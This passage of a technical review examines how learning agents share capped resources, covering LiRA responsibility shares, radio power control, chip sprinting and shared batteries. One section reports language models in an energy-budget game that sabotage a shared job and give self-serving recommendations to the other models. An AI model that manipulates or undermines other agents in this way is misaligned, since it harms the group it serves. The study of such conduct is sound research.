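Between updates to the limits, each device assumes that the others use the server exactly as often as their limits allow. Its rewards then don't depend on what the others are learning, so its learning problem stays fixed. The assumption is exact on average if congestion grows in proportion to the number of users, and approximate otherwise. In preliminary tests on toy problems, the method did better than centralised and fully independent learners, especially with many devices.

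Fixed budgets are also useful as a backup. *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, 2019) develops algorithms for dividing a limited resource in advance and for reallocating it during operation. De Nijs suggests that agents could fall back on the advance division when a communication failure prevents reallocation.

### Unequal shares of the price

A common price determines how much each agent gives up, but a designer might want one agent to give up more. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor. One carries an urgent package and the other is on its way to collect one. Either could yield to avoid a collision, but a delay would matter more for the loaded robot.

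They give each agent a share ρᵢ of the price. The shares add up to 1, and with N agents, agent i's penalty per unit of use is

Nλρᵢ

With equal shares, each agent's penalty is simply λ. Let the bakery's share be ρ and the laundry's 1 − ρ. The bakery then draws 8 − 2λρ kilowatts and the laundry draws 6 − 2λ(1 − ρ). Their total is 14 − 2λ whatever the shares, so the multiplier still settles at 2 and the bakery draws

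x = 8 − 4ρ

As ρ goes from 0 to 1, x goes from 8 to 4, so the possible shares cover the whole range of equilibria. Rosen's definition requires positive shares, which excludes the two endpoints. The total gain is 46 − 16(ρ − 1/2)², which is highest when the shares are equal.

Unequal shares therefore can't raise the total gain in this example. More generally, if the gains are concave, the cap is convex and learning has finished, equal shares already maximise the sum unless one agent's use directly affects another's reward or the designer gives the agents unequal weights. Both exceptions are easy to build into the example:

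- If the laundry's gain counts three times as much as the bakery's, the best split is 5 kilowatts each, which the bakery reaches with a share of 3/4.
- If heat from the bakery's ovens costs the laundry 2 for every kilowatt the bakery draws, equal shares still lead to 6 and 4 kilowatts, because the heat doesn't change what either program can gain by its own choices. The total gain is then 34. With a share of 3/4 for the bakery, they draw 5 each and the total is 35.

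Cao and colleagues work out similar cases. In one, two agents share two capped resources and affect each other's rewards in opposite ways. The best arrangement gives one agent 3/4 of the price for one resource and 1/4 of the price for the other.

Unequal shares can also help while programs are still learning. A program that still draws more than is good for it may correct itself faster under a larger penalty. The shares then make up for its mistake, so their benefit should shrink as the program improves.

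### Learning the shares

Cao and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), adjusts the shares during training. It repeats these steps:

1. Save the current state of all the learners.
2. Start several independent copies of the training from that point and run each for a few updates with the current shares.
3. Measure the agents' total reward in each copy, without the penalties, and estimate how a small change in each share would have changed it.
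4. Change the shares in the direction that raises the estimate, and discard the copies.
5. Continue the real training with the new shares, while the multiplier keeps responding to total use.

A share affects later rewards in two ways. It changes what an agent learns from a given batch of experience, and the changed agent then collects different experience. The estimate includes both effects, so each copy has to run for at least two updates.

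Their main theorem generalises what happens in the building. Under conditions like Rosen's, each set of positive shares leads to exactly one equilibrium, and a small change in the shares moves that equilibrium smoothly. Total use stays exactly at any cap the agents have reached, while the sum of their returns can change. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement over equal shares, and in the building any move away from equal shares makes the total return worse.

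Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four simulated tasks:

- In CityLearn, three buildings control their cooling. Each earns a reward for its own comfort, and the shared budget limits how much electricity they draw above a grid cap over 719 steps.
- In MABIM, an inventory simulation, 400 agents each manage the stock of one product, with shared limits on rejected orders at two links between warehouses and stores.
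- In Harvest, seven agents gather from a regrowing stock under one shared cost limit.
- In MetaDrive, four cars share a limit on the rate of safety events.

They compared LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs, or six for MetaDrive:

| Task | Measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
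|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn | Total return (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| | Excess electricity (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| MABIM | Total return (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| | Rejections, link 1 (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
| | Rejections, link 2 (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
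| Harvest | Total return | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| | Shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| MetaDrive | Total return | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

LiRA has the highest average return in every task. It beats equal shares by 29% in MetaDrive but by less than 1% in MABIM. The evidence for each task is weak. If we treat the runs as independent, each advantage over equal shares is only about 1.0 to 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The runs used matching random seeds, so comparing them seed by seed might be more precise. All four differences favor LiRA, which is somewhat encouraging.

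The averages also hide budget violations. Of three CityLearn runs with a mean of 28.73 kWh and a standard deviation of 7.48 kWh, at least one must have exceeded the budget by more than 4 kWh. At least one of the runs with equal shares must have exceeded it too. In MABIM, all three methods exceeded the limit on one of the two links.

### Where the gains came from

All four tasks give every agent the same weight, so unequal weights can't explain the gains. In CityLearn, cross-effects can't explain them either, because each building's reward depends only on its own comfort. The remaining explanations for CityLearn are unfinished learning or returns that are not concave.

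A closer look at one CityLearn run supports this. With equal shares, Building 1 was too cold for 314 of the 719 steps and Building 2 for 232, while Building 3 was mostly too warm when it was uncomfortable. LiRA gave the two overcooled buildings larger shares:

| | Building 1 | Building 2 | Building 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the price | 0.395 | 0.387 | 0.218 |
| Change in electricity (kWh) | −37.6 | −32.7 | −18.9 |
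| Change in return (thousands) | +4.43 | +0.48 | −0.03 |

Building 1 gained comfort by using less electricity. It could have made roughly this change under equal shares without breaking the cap, so it wasn't playing a best response and the three buildings weren't at an equilibrium. LiRA seems to have corrected a badly trained controller, which is useful but isn't what the theorem describes. Longer training with equal shares might have achieved much the same, and would be a fairer comparison because LiRA ran sixteen extra training updates in its copies for every ten real ones.

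The result also depends on LiRA's own settings. Cao and colleagues tried six nearby settings in CityLearn on the same three seeds. Three gave lower returns than equal shares, and all six exceeded the electricity budget on average. The setting used in the main results was the best of the seven, so LiRA's advantage may partly reflect the choice of setting.

In Harvest, the agents used only about half of the allowed cost. With that much slack, the multiplier should fall to zero, and then the shares make no difference. Any real benefit must therefore come from a period in training when the multiplier was still positive.

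### When no single price works

In the building, a higher price always reduces use smoothly. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give a small example where this breaks down. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2, and both receive the same reward:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Action 2** | 2 | 4 |

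When both agents choose action 2, they use one unit of a resource. The cap allows an average use of one half, so they can both choose action 2 at most half the time. If the agents randomise independently, the highest average reward they can get within the cap is 3.09, when each chooses action 2 with a probability of about 0.71.

No price leads them there. At any price below 1, the best joint choice is for both to take action 2 all the time, which breaks the cap. At any price above 1, the best joint choice is for both to take action 1, which earns only 3. At exactly 1 the two choices are equally good, so an algorithm that has found the right price may still return the one that breaks the cap.

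If the agents shared a coin flip, they could both take action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. They would earn 3.5 on average and stay within the cap. A single controller that chose both actions could do the same, which is why prices work for one agent with an average limit but can fail for several agents that act separately.

Independent learners may do worse than 3.09 here. If both start with action 2, the price has to rise above 2 before either gains by switching on its own. One then switches to action 1, and the other follows. After that, the reward stays at 3 even if the price falls back to zero, because an agent that returns to action 2 alone lowers the reward to 2.

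### What the proofs guarantee for independent learners

Under a shared cap, other learners change both an agent's rewards and the choices it is allowed to make. Most guarantees therefore cover special kinds of games, such as potential games. The building example is a potential game, with the total gain as its potential function.

Alatur and colleagues extend this idea to Markov games with shared constraints and prove that their algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium. The algorithm starts from an allowed joint policy. In each round, every agent works out its best allowed change, but only the agent with the most to gain changes its policy. This repeats until no agent can gain much. Since one agent moves at a time, two agents can't both claim the last unit of a resource. If the agents have to learn the rules from samples, doubling the game's length can multiply the number of samples needed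 for this guarantee by up to about 256, even with a simulator that lets them sample any state.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes the need for agents to take turns updating. All agents update at once, and each sees the shared state and its own actions and rewards. They reach an approximate equilibrium if the constraints meet some technical conditions.

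Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, in games without changing states, an equilibrium exists even if a mixture of two allowed joint choices can be forbidden, provided that the constraints are concave for each agent separately and well behaved at their boundaries. This covers the coin-less example above. There, one agent may always take action 2 while the other takes it half the time, or the other way round, but an even mixture of these two choices, in which both agents take action 2 three-quarters of the time, exceeds the cap.

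For potential games of this kind, they also give an independent learning rule, which adds to each agent's gain a term that falls without limit as total use approaches the cap. In the building, this term could be 0.1 × ln(10 − x − y). The two programs would then settle at about 9.95 kilowatts in total, close to the best split. They would approach the cap from below, whereas the multiplier in the earlier table approached it from above. The number of updates needed grows with the inverse cube of the allowed error, so halving the error can take eight times as many updates.

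This guarantee requires exact gradients and a starting point that satisfies the constraints. Under a power cap, an obvious starting point is for every agent to draw almost no power. With more complicated constraints, finding any joint choice that satisfies them can be computationally hard.

Games without a potential function need a different assumption, usually strong monotonicity. Roughly, changes in agents' use must affect their own marginal costs more than each other's. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, prove convergence for agents that see only their own costs and how far total use is above or below a linear cap. They treat the multiplier as an extra player that gains when the others exceed the cap. Halving the error bound takes about 16 times as many rounds if each agent measures its cost once per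 round, and about 4 times as many if it measures twice.

Many physical limits are nonlinear. The heat in a cable, for example, rises with the square of the current. Tatarenko and colleagues explain that multiplier methods with a fixed step size lose their guarantees under such limits, because the effect of a price on an agent depends on how much everyone is already using, and the price has no upper limit. Their 2026 method replaces multipliers with a penalty for breaking the cap. Each agent includes this penalty in its updates, and the penalty grows relative to the agent's own objective as learning goes on. In the decentralised version, neighbours exchange estimates of what everyone is using, so the agents are not fully independent.

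### Learners with deep networks

Deep networks break several of these assumptions. The bakery's gain has a single peak, so a program that keeps improving will find it. A policy network's return, as a function of its thousands of weights, usually has many peaks, and learning can stop at a low one. Equal prices then don't guarantee the best split, and two runs with the same shares can end at different peaks. The networks also learn from noisy estimates, so a method that relies on exact gradients to stay below a cap may exceed it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks violate the conditions of their theorem and that LiRA's adjustments to the shares don't guarantee an improvement.

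Restricting how the agents affect each other can recover some guarantees. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, assume that the cap is the only link between agents, so one agent's actions never change another's state or reward. Each agent learns in advance how to act at many values of the multiplier. During operation, it keeps its own copy of the multiplier, and neighbours repeatedly average their copies until they roughly agree.

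In a simulated power grid, agents whose multipliers didn't converge met the capacity limit only by postponing their demand indefinitely. The same policies met both the limit and the demand once the agents averaged their multipliers. Costs were within 0.2% of a central controller's, and the method worked with up to 1,000 agents. But the limit applied to average use over a long period, so the agents could still exceed it for a while and trip a building's circuit breaker.

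## Power and energy budgets in experiments and engineered systems

In the shared building, the cap was the only link between the bakery and the laundry. Radio transmitters on the same channel affect each other even without a cap, because each one's signal interferes with the other's receiver. Their power is electrical, and each transmitter usually has a private budget, which is the maximum power it can transmit.

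### Radio transmitters that raise their power

Suppose two transmitters each want a signal twice as strong as the noise and interference at their receiver. The noise is 0.1, and each receiver also picks up a fraction g of the other transmitter's power, called the cross-gain. Transmitter 1 then needs a power of

p₁ = 2(0.1 + g p₂)

and transmitter 2 needs the same with the numbers exchanged. Alone, each would need 0.2. If both start there and keep adjusting to each other, their powers develop like this:

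| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-gain 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cross-gain 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 5.19 |

With a cross-gain of 0.2, both transmitters settle at a power of 1/3. With a cross-gain of 0.6, their powers grow without limit, even though each transmitter's target signal quality is fixed. At equal powers, each signal can never be more than 1/0.6 = 1.67 times the combined noise and interference, however much power both use.

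*A Simple Distributed Autonomous Power Control Algorithm and its Convergence* (Foschini and Miljanic, 1993) analyses this rule for any number of transmitters. Each transmitter resets its power to the level it would need if the others kept theirs fixed. If some set of powers meets every target, the powers converge to it exponentially fast from any start, even though all the transmitters adjust at the same time. For two transmitters with equal cross-gains, a solution exists when 1/g is greater than the target. In the example, the target is 2 and 1/g is 5 in the first case and 1.67 in the second, so only the first case has a solution. The proof assumes that the gains stay fixed, so it doesn't cover users who move.

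Giving each transmitter a private power budget stops the escalation. If neither can exceed a power of 1, both end up at 1, and each signal is 1.43 times the combined noise and interference. Yates (1995) proves more generally, in *A framework for uplink power control in cellular radio systems*, that rules of this kind still settle at a unique point when transmitters have maximum powers. But both transmitters in the example miss their target, and raising both limits to 10 would improve the ratio only to 1.64.

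The budget also doesn't make the two transmitters cooperate. At full power, neither ever meets its target, but if they took turns, each could meet it half the time with a power of only 0.2. *Choose Your Battles* (2025) considers transmitters that choose a channel as well as a power. With a second channel, the two could use different channels, and each would need a power of only 0.2 to meet its target all the time.

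A shared cap of 2 on their total power would allow more outcomes. The transmitters could settle at 1 each, or at 1.18 and 0.82. With the unequal split, the first transmitter exactly meets its target and the second gets a ratio of only 1.01, so a transmitter would benefit from claiming power early.

Penalizing power use can help when transmitters use more power than they need. Data rates often rise in steps, so several power levels can give the same rate. *Distributed resource allocation in cognitive radio networks with a game learning approach* (2025) points out that transmitters rewarded only for their own capacity have no reason to prefer the lowest of these levels. The study therefore reduces the reward according to the power used. Even a small penalty can lead a transmitter to choose the lowest level, which helps its neighbours without lowering its own data rate.

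A small penalty for using power may not restrain transmitters when interference is strong. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (2025) simulates 20 radio links, each with a maximum power and a penalty for using power. The links hardly affected each other at low interference, but at high interference all the transmitters used their maximum power and the total data rate fell. The penalty's weight was fixed throughout this comparison, and a higher one might have prevented this. The study's methods search for equilibria, so the result is better evidence about where self-interested transmitters would settle than about how independent learners behave.

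Another option is to include every node's power use in each agent's reward. In *Cooperative MARL-Based Energy-Efficient Power Control for Two-Hop Relaying Networks* (2026), each relay has its own maximum power, but all relays receive the same reward, which is the capacity of the whole connection divided by the nodes' total power use. A relay therefore lowers its own reward if it raises its power and makes the network less efficient.

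*Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?* (2026) studies learners that share a channel that can carry only one message at a time. They can't see each other's actions or rewards. Each learner gets a reward for a successful transmission and a penalty for a collision. Suppose a success earns 1, a collision earns −1, and silence earns 0. Two agents that each transmit at random half the time are in equilibrium, but each averages 0, no more than if it never transmitted. If they alternated, each would average 0.5.

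### Chips that share a circuit breaker

Data centres often install more servers than their electricity supply can run at full power, because the servers rarely all need full power at once. *The Computational Sprinting Game* (Fan, Zahedi and Lee, 2016) studies computer chips that can sprint, meaning they briefly use extra power to run much faster. A chip normally ran three cores. During a sprint it ran twelve at a higher speed, completed work 2 to 7 times as fast and used about 1.8 times as much power.

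Each chip is limited by its own heat and by the circuit breaker shared by the whole rack of servers. After a sprint of about 150 seconds, a chip needs about 300 seconds to cool. In the study's model, the breaker never trips if fewer than a quarter of the chips sprint and always trips if more than three-quarters do. Between those points, the probability of a trip rises linearly. After a trip, batteries supply the power to finish the current sprints. No chip may sprint again until the batteries have recharged, which takes eight to ten times as long as a sprint.

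A program for each chip decides at the start of each period whether to sprint. In equilibrium it sprints if the benefit u is large enough:

u > γ(V_A − V_C)(1 − P)

V_A is the expected future return of a chip that is ready to sprint, V_C is that of a chip that has to cool, and P is the probability that the breaker trips. The right-hand side is the value of saving the sprint for later. A coordinator finds the equilibrium by guessing P, working out the best thresholds, and counting how many chips would then sprint. This gives a new P, and the coordinator repeats this until P stops changing. The programs don't have to learn the thresholds.

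The length of the recovery doesn't appear in this rule because a trip stops every chip from sprinting, including those that held back, and one chip among a thousand hardly changes the probability of a trip. A higher P lowers the threshold, since a saved sprint is worth less if a trip may prevent the chip from using it. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues found that chips sprinted more readily when the shared limit was tighter, so that fewer sprinters were enough to trip the breaker.

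A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the benefit of a sprint is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 in each period. Cooling takes two periods on average, recovery takes about eight, and γ is 0.99. Ignoring the unusual periods just after a recovery, the results are:

| | Self-interested equilibrium | Best common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest benefit worth a sprint | 3.6 | 5.0 |
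| Chips sprinting, outside recovery | 28% | 25% |
| Chance of a trip per period | 6% | 0% |
| Average gain per chip and period | 1.26 | 1.88 |

Three extra percentage points of sprinting reduce the group's gain by a third, because the rack then spends about a third of its time in recovery. But a chip maximizing its own gain would not keep to the higher threshold of 5. If all the others used 5, the breaker would never trip, and a single chip would do best to sprint whenever the benefit was above 3.8.

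To test the equilibrium, Fan and colleagues recorded eleven data-analysis programs on real processors and used the recordings to simulate 1,000 chips. Chips using the equilibrium thresholds completed up to 6.8 times as many tasks per second as greedy chips, which sprint whenever they can. In a representative program, greedy chips spent more than half their time in recovery. Another rule made chips wait longer and longer after repeated trips. It kept the rack safe, but chips spent nearly 40% of their time ready to sprint without doing so. Chips using the equilibrium thresholds completed up to 4.8 times as many tasks as chips following this rule.

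For most programs, the equilibrium also reached about 90% of the throughput of the best common threshold, but it reached only 36% for linear regression and 65% for a program that calculates correlations. These two programs gain about the same from every sprint, so a chip gains little by waiting for a better moment, and self-interested chips held back mainly when waiting also benefited them.

The equilibrium performs worse when recovery takes longer, because the thresholds hardly change while each trip does more harm. Even if the rack could never recover from a trip, the chips would eventually trip the breaker. Fan and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma and suggest that the coordinator could permanently ban any chip that sprints too often. The threat could keep the chips at the higher threshold, but the coordinator would have to see which chips were sprinting.

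### Buildings that share a power line or a battery

In the sprinting game, a chip's reward doesn't depend on whether its own sprint contributed to a trip. *PowerGridworld* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) put the shared limit directly into the rewards. It simulated three buildings on one electrical connection, each with heating and cooling, solar panels and a battery. Solar output dropped suddenly when demand was high, so the voltage could fall too low if each building was controlled only for its own comfort and energy use. Each building's reward therefore also included a third of a large penalty for voltage outside the allowed range.

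Voltage violations fell to zero over 350 rounds of training. The penalty's weight was fixed, unlike the multipliers described earlier. During training, each building's value estimate used the states and actions of all three buildings, so they weren't independent learners. The experiment had no version without the penalty, so it can't show how much of the improvement the penalty caused. It does show that learners with separate goals can satisfy a shared physical limit when breaking it lowers their own rewards.

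A battery is a harder case because energy used now is unavailable later. In *Learning a Multi-Agent Controller for Shared Energy Storage System*, Liu and Chen (2023) trained agents to control two buildings and a shared 10-kilowatt-hour battery, each with its own reward. The battery agent learned to charge when electricity was cheap. The building agents lost reward for uncomfortable temperatures and for the cost of grid electricity, but not for using battery energy.

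Liu and Chen report energy savings of about 2% to 22% compared with buildings that had no battery, in a setting that gave comfort relatively little weight. With more weight on comfort, the buildings sometimes used more energy than those without a battery. The measure also combines both buildings' energy use, so it can't show whether one left the other short. That would be worth checking, because each building's own reward gave it no reason to leave any charge for its neighbour.

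### Language models that pay for every token

In *The Energy Society*, energy is a score, not electricity. Five small language models spend it on each token, a short piece of text, that they generate while reasoning or answering. A model that runs out shuts down until another gives it energy. The cost of a response is

0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size)

where size is in billions of parameters. A model of size 4 pays 0.030 per token and one of size 9 pays 0.045.

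In each of 30 rounds, the models recommend actions to each other, and then each chooses to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. The jobs are multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. Each model has its own energy budget, but the jobs are shared, and models that solve the same one split the reward.

The researchers used two prompts. One told each model to maximise its own energy, and the other told it to maximise the total energy of all five. Averages over five runs were:

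| Model | Rounds active, own-energy prompt | Rounds active, group-energy prompt | Donations, share of actions, group-energy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

Under the own-energy prompt, no model donated. Under the group-energy prompt, almost all donations went to the two larger models, which stayed active longer, while two of the smaller ones sometimes shut down. The five models' combined active time rose only from 109 rounds to 112, so the donations mostly moved activity between models.

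The donors were trying to help by reviving their partners, but the donations probably worked against the group's stated goal of maximising total energy. The two larger models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units from jobs for each unit they used, so a unit given to either of them would tend to shrink the group's total once the model used it.

### Separating the budget from the prompt

Another version of the experiment deducted 0.015 units of energy per token from every model, whatever its size. No model shut down or donated energy under either prompt. The group-energy prompt alone therefore wasn't enough to produce donations, and neither was the threat of shutdown under the own-energy prompt. Donations became common only when the models had a shared goal and some were running out of energy.

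This version made tokens cheaper for everybody, halving the price for the small models and cutting it by two-thirds for the largest. It therefore also tests whether the models write less when tokens are expensive. Dividing their average spending by the price gives approximate numbers of tokens per round under the own-energy prompt:

| Model | Size-based price | Uniform, lower price |
|---|---|---|
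| Gemma4-E4B | 4,230 | 4,370 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3,470 | 3,660 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,670 | 4,730 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,780 | 7,650 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10,020 | 10,220 |

The models used almost the same number of tokens at both prices. The prompt included the price, but the price mainly determined how long the models could stay active. The experiment had no version with free tokens, so charging for tokens may still have affected how many the models used. Larger models might also respond more to the price.

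The effect of scarcity also depended on the prompt. The three small models described earlier, which stayed active with half as many jobs, had the own-energy prompt. Under the group-energy prompt, Gemma shut down at least once in three of five runs with half as many jobs, compared with two of five with more jobs. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance.

Under the own-energy prompt, collisions, in which models chose the same job, rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run without discussion. This seems to be mostly because more models were active. Discussion uses tokens, so without it the larger models stayed active longer and more models competed for jobs. For each pair of models attempting jobs, there were about 0.09 collisions per round with or without discussion.

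In another version, a model could give up 10 units to make one job worthless to everybody. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times, all under the own-energy prompt. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage used up the model's turn and did not directly increase its energy. In Gathering, by contrast, removing a rival left more apples for the attacker.

The models' recommendations showed more self-interest. Under the own-energy prompt, the models more often recommended the same job to several others without choosing it themselves, and they sometimes asked for donations. Unlike sabotage, a bad recommendation could interfere with others without using up a turn.

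### The same price under different prompts

Yao and colleagues tested the prompt's effect more clearly, because they could change the prompt without changing the payoffs. In the bidding game described earlier, the prompt largely determined whether the agents cooperated.

In their other game, the price rises with use. Each agent chooses a quantity and pays that quantity multiplied by the total quantity all agents choose. If two agents each value a unit at 15, each chooses 5 units at equilibrium and earns 25. If each chose 3.75 units instead, each would earn 28.1.

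In one run, both agents started with a quantity of 5. One reduced its quantity to 4 and then 3.75, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the experimenters raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, the second agent responded with 5. The second agent returned to 3.75 after they lowered the first agent's quantity to 2.5. Cooperation also weakened towards the end, when an agent raised its own quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in the final round.

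This cooperation depended on conditions that many shared resources don't meet. When one agent valued the resource much more than the other, both switched abruptly to pursuing their own payoffs. When the prompt didn't make clear how many rounds to consider, the agents moved unpredictably between short-term and long-term play.

In the larger groups mentioned earlier, agents that saw only the total acted erratically, although the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models care about fairness. Another possible reason is that agents can't tell from the total who used too much. In a group of two, each agent can work out the other's use by subtracting its own from the total.

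### Private or shared, cut-off or price, visible or hidden

A private budget limits how much an agent uses but gives it no reason to consider its neighbours. This is enough when the budgets add up to a safe total and the agents affect each other only through the supply. The radio transmitters, however, interfere with each other's signals even when they stay within their limits. If agents can transfer their allowances, as in *The Energy Society*, a private budget is also no longer a firm limit on any one of them.

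When agents share a limit, it matters who bears the loss from exceeding it. Tripping the circuit breaker causes a large loss, but it falls on every chip equally, so it hardly affects a chip's decision to sprint. Charging for each sprint can correct this. In the worked example, a charge of 2.55 per sprint would make it in each chip's own interest to wait for a benefit of at least 5. Exactly a quarter of the chips would sprint, the breaker would never trip, and the average gain would rise from 1.26 to 1.88, not counting the charge.

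A price changes a reinforcement learner's behavior because it is part of the reward the agent learns from. The language models in *The Energy Society* had fixed weights and only read about the price, and their token use barely changed. For such agents, a price may need a hard limit as a backup.

The information agents need depends on their goal. A transmitter can reach its target by measuring only the total interference, and a chip needs only its threshold, so neither has to know what any particular neighbour is doing. Cooperation that relies on retaliation against individuals requires more information, because someone must identify who broke the agreement. A building manager could charge every business the same price per kilowatt if each had its own meter. If the manager could measure only total power, they could neither bill a business for its use nor ban the one that took too much.

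## How learning agents come to cooperate, and when their cooperation harms others

Retaliation can sustain cooperation, but independent learners tend to unlearn it. Take the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far, and suppose agent j cooperates with the same probability q in every round. Agent i cooperates with probability p after j has defected and with probability p + k after j has cooperated, so k measures how strongly i reciprocates. Tit-for-tat has p = 0 and k = 1. Over many rounds, i cooperates a fraction p + kq of the time, and the average payoffs per round are

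Uᵢ = 1 + 3q − (p + kq)

Uⱼ = 1 + 3(p + kq) − q

Agent j's payoff changes by 3k − 1 per unit of q, so j learns to cooperate only if k is above 1/3. But i's payoff falls by q per unit of k. As long as i treats j's policy as fixed, rewarding j's cooperation only reduces i's payoff, so i lowers k. Once k falls below 1/3, j learns to defect.

### Anticipating the other agent's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule, called LOLA, that takes the other agent's learning into account. Agent i assumes that j is about to take one learning step of size η in the direction that raises j's return:

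Δθⱼ = η · ∂Uⱼ/∂θⱼ

Agent i then tries to increase its return after that step, which for small steps is approximately

Uᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ + Δθⱼ) ≈ Uᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ) + Δθⱼ · ∂Uᵢ/∂θⱼ

Since Δθⱼ depends on θᵢ, differentiating with respect to θᵢ gives

∂Uᵢ/∂θᵢ + η · (∂Uᵢ/∂θⱼ) · (∂²Uⱼ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ)

The first term is ordinary independent learning. The second multiplies how much j's conduct matters to i by how much i's policy changes the direction in which j learns. (Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, for the effect of θᵢ on ∂Uᵢ/∂θⱼ.)

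In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second derivative is zero, so a LOLA agent defects like any other. In the repeated game above, the gradient for k becomes −q + 3η(3 − k). With q = 0.5, k = 0.2 and η = 0.2, it is −0.5 for an independent learner but +1.18 for a LOLA agent, which therefore learns to reciprocate more. The extra term for p is zero, so the agent still learns to cooperate less after a defection, and the two changes together move it towards tit-for-tat.

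The result depends on how fast i expects j to learn. When both cooperate fully (q = k = 1), the gradient for k is +0.2 if η is 0.2, but −0.4 if η is 0.1. An agent that expects its partner to learn slowly therefore starts to reciprocate less.

Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. With exact gradients, independent learners averaged −1.98 per round and LOLA agents −1.06. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent got −1.28 against an independent learner, which got −1.54, still better than the −2 from mutual defection.

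LOLA agents were also tested in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent pick up coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. Each coin therefore added an average of 0.6 points to the LOLA pair's total, compared with zero for independent learners. A new coin appeared whenever an agent took one, so the harm came from the scoring rule, not from a shortage of coins.

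These LOLA agents could read each other's policy parameters, which competitors would rarely allow. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, only about 60% of the coins they collected were their own colour, which works out to 0.2 points per coin.

LOLA's model of its partner is also wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) points out that each agent then assumes the other is an independent learner, and expects to influence it without having to adapt in return. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". According to *LOQA* (2024), their alternative blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

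### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that can influence its partner's learning can use that influence to take most of the gains from cooperation, which game theorists call extortion. In the example above, suppose i sets p = 0 and k = 0.4. Agent j then does best to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.2 per round, barely more than the 1 from mutual defection. Agent i cooperates only 40% of the time and earns 3.6.

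In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that agents that could observe their partners learning over many games learned to extort independent learners. When two of these extorting agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated. Groups that included both observing agents and independent learners learned to cooperate, but groups of only observing agents stayed in mutual defection. The independent learners were necessary because the observing agents could influence them.

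This also explains why two LOLA agents get low returns when they look many learning steps ahead. The partner each agent predicts has by then become easy to extort, while the real partner is itself trying to extort, so both agents learn to extort. When they look only a few steps ahead, the predicted partner still resembles the real one.

The method of Meulemans and colleagues doesn't need access to the partner's parameters, but it must account for the fact that partners usually learn from many games at once. If a partner averages over 100 games, one action changes its next update by only about a hundredth as much as if it learned from a single game, but that update affects all 100 games that follow. The method therefore credits the action with later returns in all the games. Methods that didn't do this led to defection when used with the same type of network.

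They also tested the method in a small two-player version of Cleanup, a game in which apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time and benefits both agents, so each would rather let the other do it. Agents can also "zap" each other, freezing the target for a while. Over five runs, agents trained with the method earned more with each other than agents trained with the older methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less. The experiment compared learning rules, not levels of apple scarcity.

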